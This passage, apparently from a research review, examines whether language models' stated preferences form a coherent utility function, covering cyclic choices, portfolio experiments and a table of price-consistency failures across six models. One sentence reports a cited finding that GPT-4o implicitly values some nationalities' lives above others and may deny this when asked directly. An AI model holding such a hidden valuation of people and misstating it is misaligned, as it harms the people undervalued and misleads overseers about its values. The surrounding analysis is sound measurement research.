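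The arbitrary answers create about 104 circular triads on average, which is only 0.5% of the 19,600 sets of three that 50 options form. A researcher who repeats the questions can still reject a single ranking with near certainty, because the model gives the same cyclic answers every time. Its accuracy and rate of cycles alone would make it look almost perfectly coherent.

Accuracy also ignores how strong each preference is, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated it after turning each choice probability into a win or loss. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.9 each, but A over C with probability only 0.6. Utilities that rank the options in the order A, B, C predict all three winners, so their accuracy is 100%. But 0.6 is well below the probability required for A over C, which is at least 0.9 under the strong condition and 0.988 under the Bradley–Terry model.

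More answers make a significance test more sensitive without making a violation any larger, so the test can eventually detect a violation too small to matter. Accuracy is a better guide to which of two randomly chosen outcomes a model will prefer, but judging whether the model has a single ranking, or how it will choose between close options, requires the probabilities.

### Portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar contrast between order and strength. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They needed to ask models with public weights each question only once, because a language model scores every possible next word before choosing one, and the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" is the log-odds of choosing "A" over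 "B".

The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also favored portfolios with higher return and lower risk, and responded smoothly to small changes in either. But their choices shifted when the researchers moved a portfolio to a different position in the list, or added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Adding the third portfolio should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

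The test for transitivity can't detect such shifts unless they reverse a choice. Suppose the odds of choosing A over B are 2.7 to 1, and adding a worse portfolio raises them to 4.5 to 1. The model still prefers A, so its ranking hasn't changed. But the log-odds have risen from 1 to 1.5, so anyone who reads them as a difference in utility will get two different answers. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that the instability becomes visible only when the model is close to indifferent.

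The task may also partly explain why there were almost no cycles. Each portfolio has only two numerical attributes, return and risk, so a fixed exchange rate between them is easy to apply, while there is no such formula for comparing jokes or moral dilemmas.

### Prices

Differences in strength matter most when a program treats a model's answers as amounts of money. For example, a travel assistant might ask a language model how much a customer would pay for each flight and then book the best deal. Ford and colleagues tested whether such answers fit a single utility function measured in dollars.

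Six models received a short description of a customer's preferences and answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first kind, they gave the most the customer would pay for an item. In the second, they gave how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

If the answers come from a single utility function, the answers to the two kinds of question must agree. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $450 for flight B, which costs $380. The customer would gain $100 from A and $70 from B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good as A. If the model is then asked to compare the flights directly and estimates that B could cost $20 more and still be as good as A, the customer should choose A by the first method and B by the second.

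The researchers also checked whether direct comparisons add up along a chain, as the triangle identity requires. They asked every question 15 times and tested whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain.

| Model | Chains that failed | Direct and separate prices that disagreed | Disagreements that clearly reversed the choice | Typical error of the best utility function for hotels |
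|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 13% | 20% of price |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2% | 45% |

The percentages for failed chains, disagreements and reversals are shares of all comparisons of that type. For every model, the researchers rejected the claim that one dollar utility function per customer could explain the answers. Answers usually disagreed more between the two kinds of question than along chains of direct comparisons. For flights and apartments, the best utility function was typically off by only 2% to 6% of the price.

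Qwen 3.6 27B failed the fewest tests but had the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. Counting failed tests would therefore be a poor way to choose the most consistent model.

These experiments measured a model's judgements about a customer, not the model's own preferences. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price, and they had no human answers for comparison. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked.

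The results are still a reason for caution about exchange rates inferred from fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but noted that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright. Such a ratio depends on how large the differences in utility are, so accurately predicting which outcome the model prefers is not enough to support it.

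### From preferences to effort

A utility function fitted to one set of choices may not predict other behavior. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This test is harder than choosing between two options because the model has to think of the best option itself. However, the model's answer still has no consequences.

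In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve language models' performance by using the models' preferences as incentives. They found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues, which suggests that a model may not work harder for an outcome to which it assigns a high utility.

The models may already have been doing their best, so no incentive could have improved their work. Or they may have ignored the promised outcome because they didn't expect to receive it. Or their rankings might affect their answers only when someone asks them to compare outcomes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need tasks on which a plain instruction to try harder improves a model's results, and outcomes that they can actually deliver.
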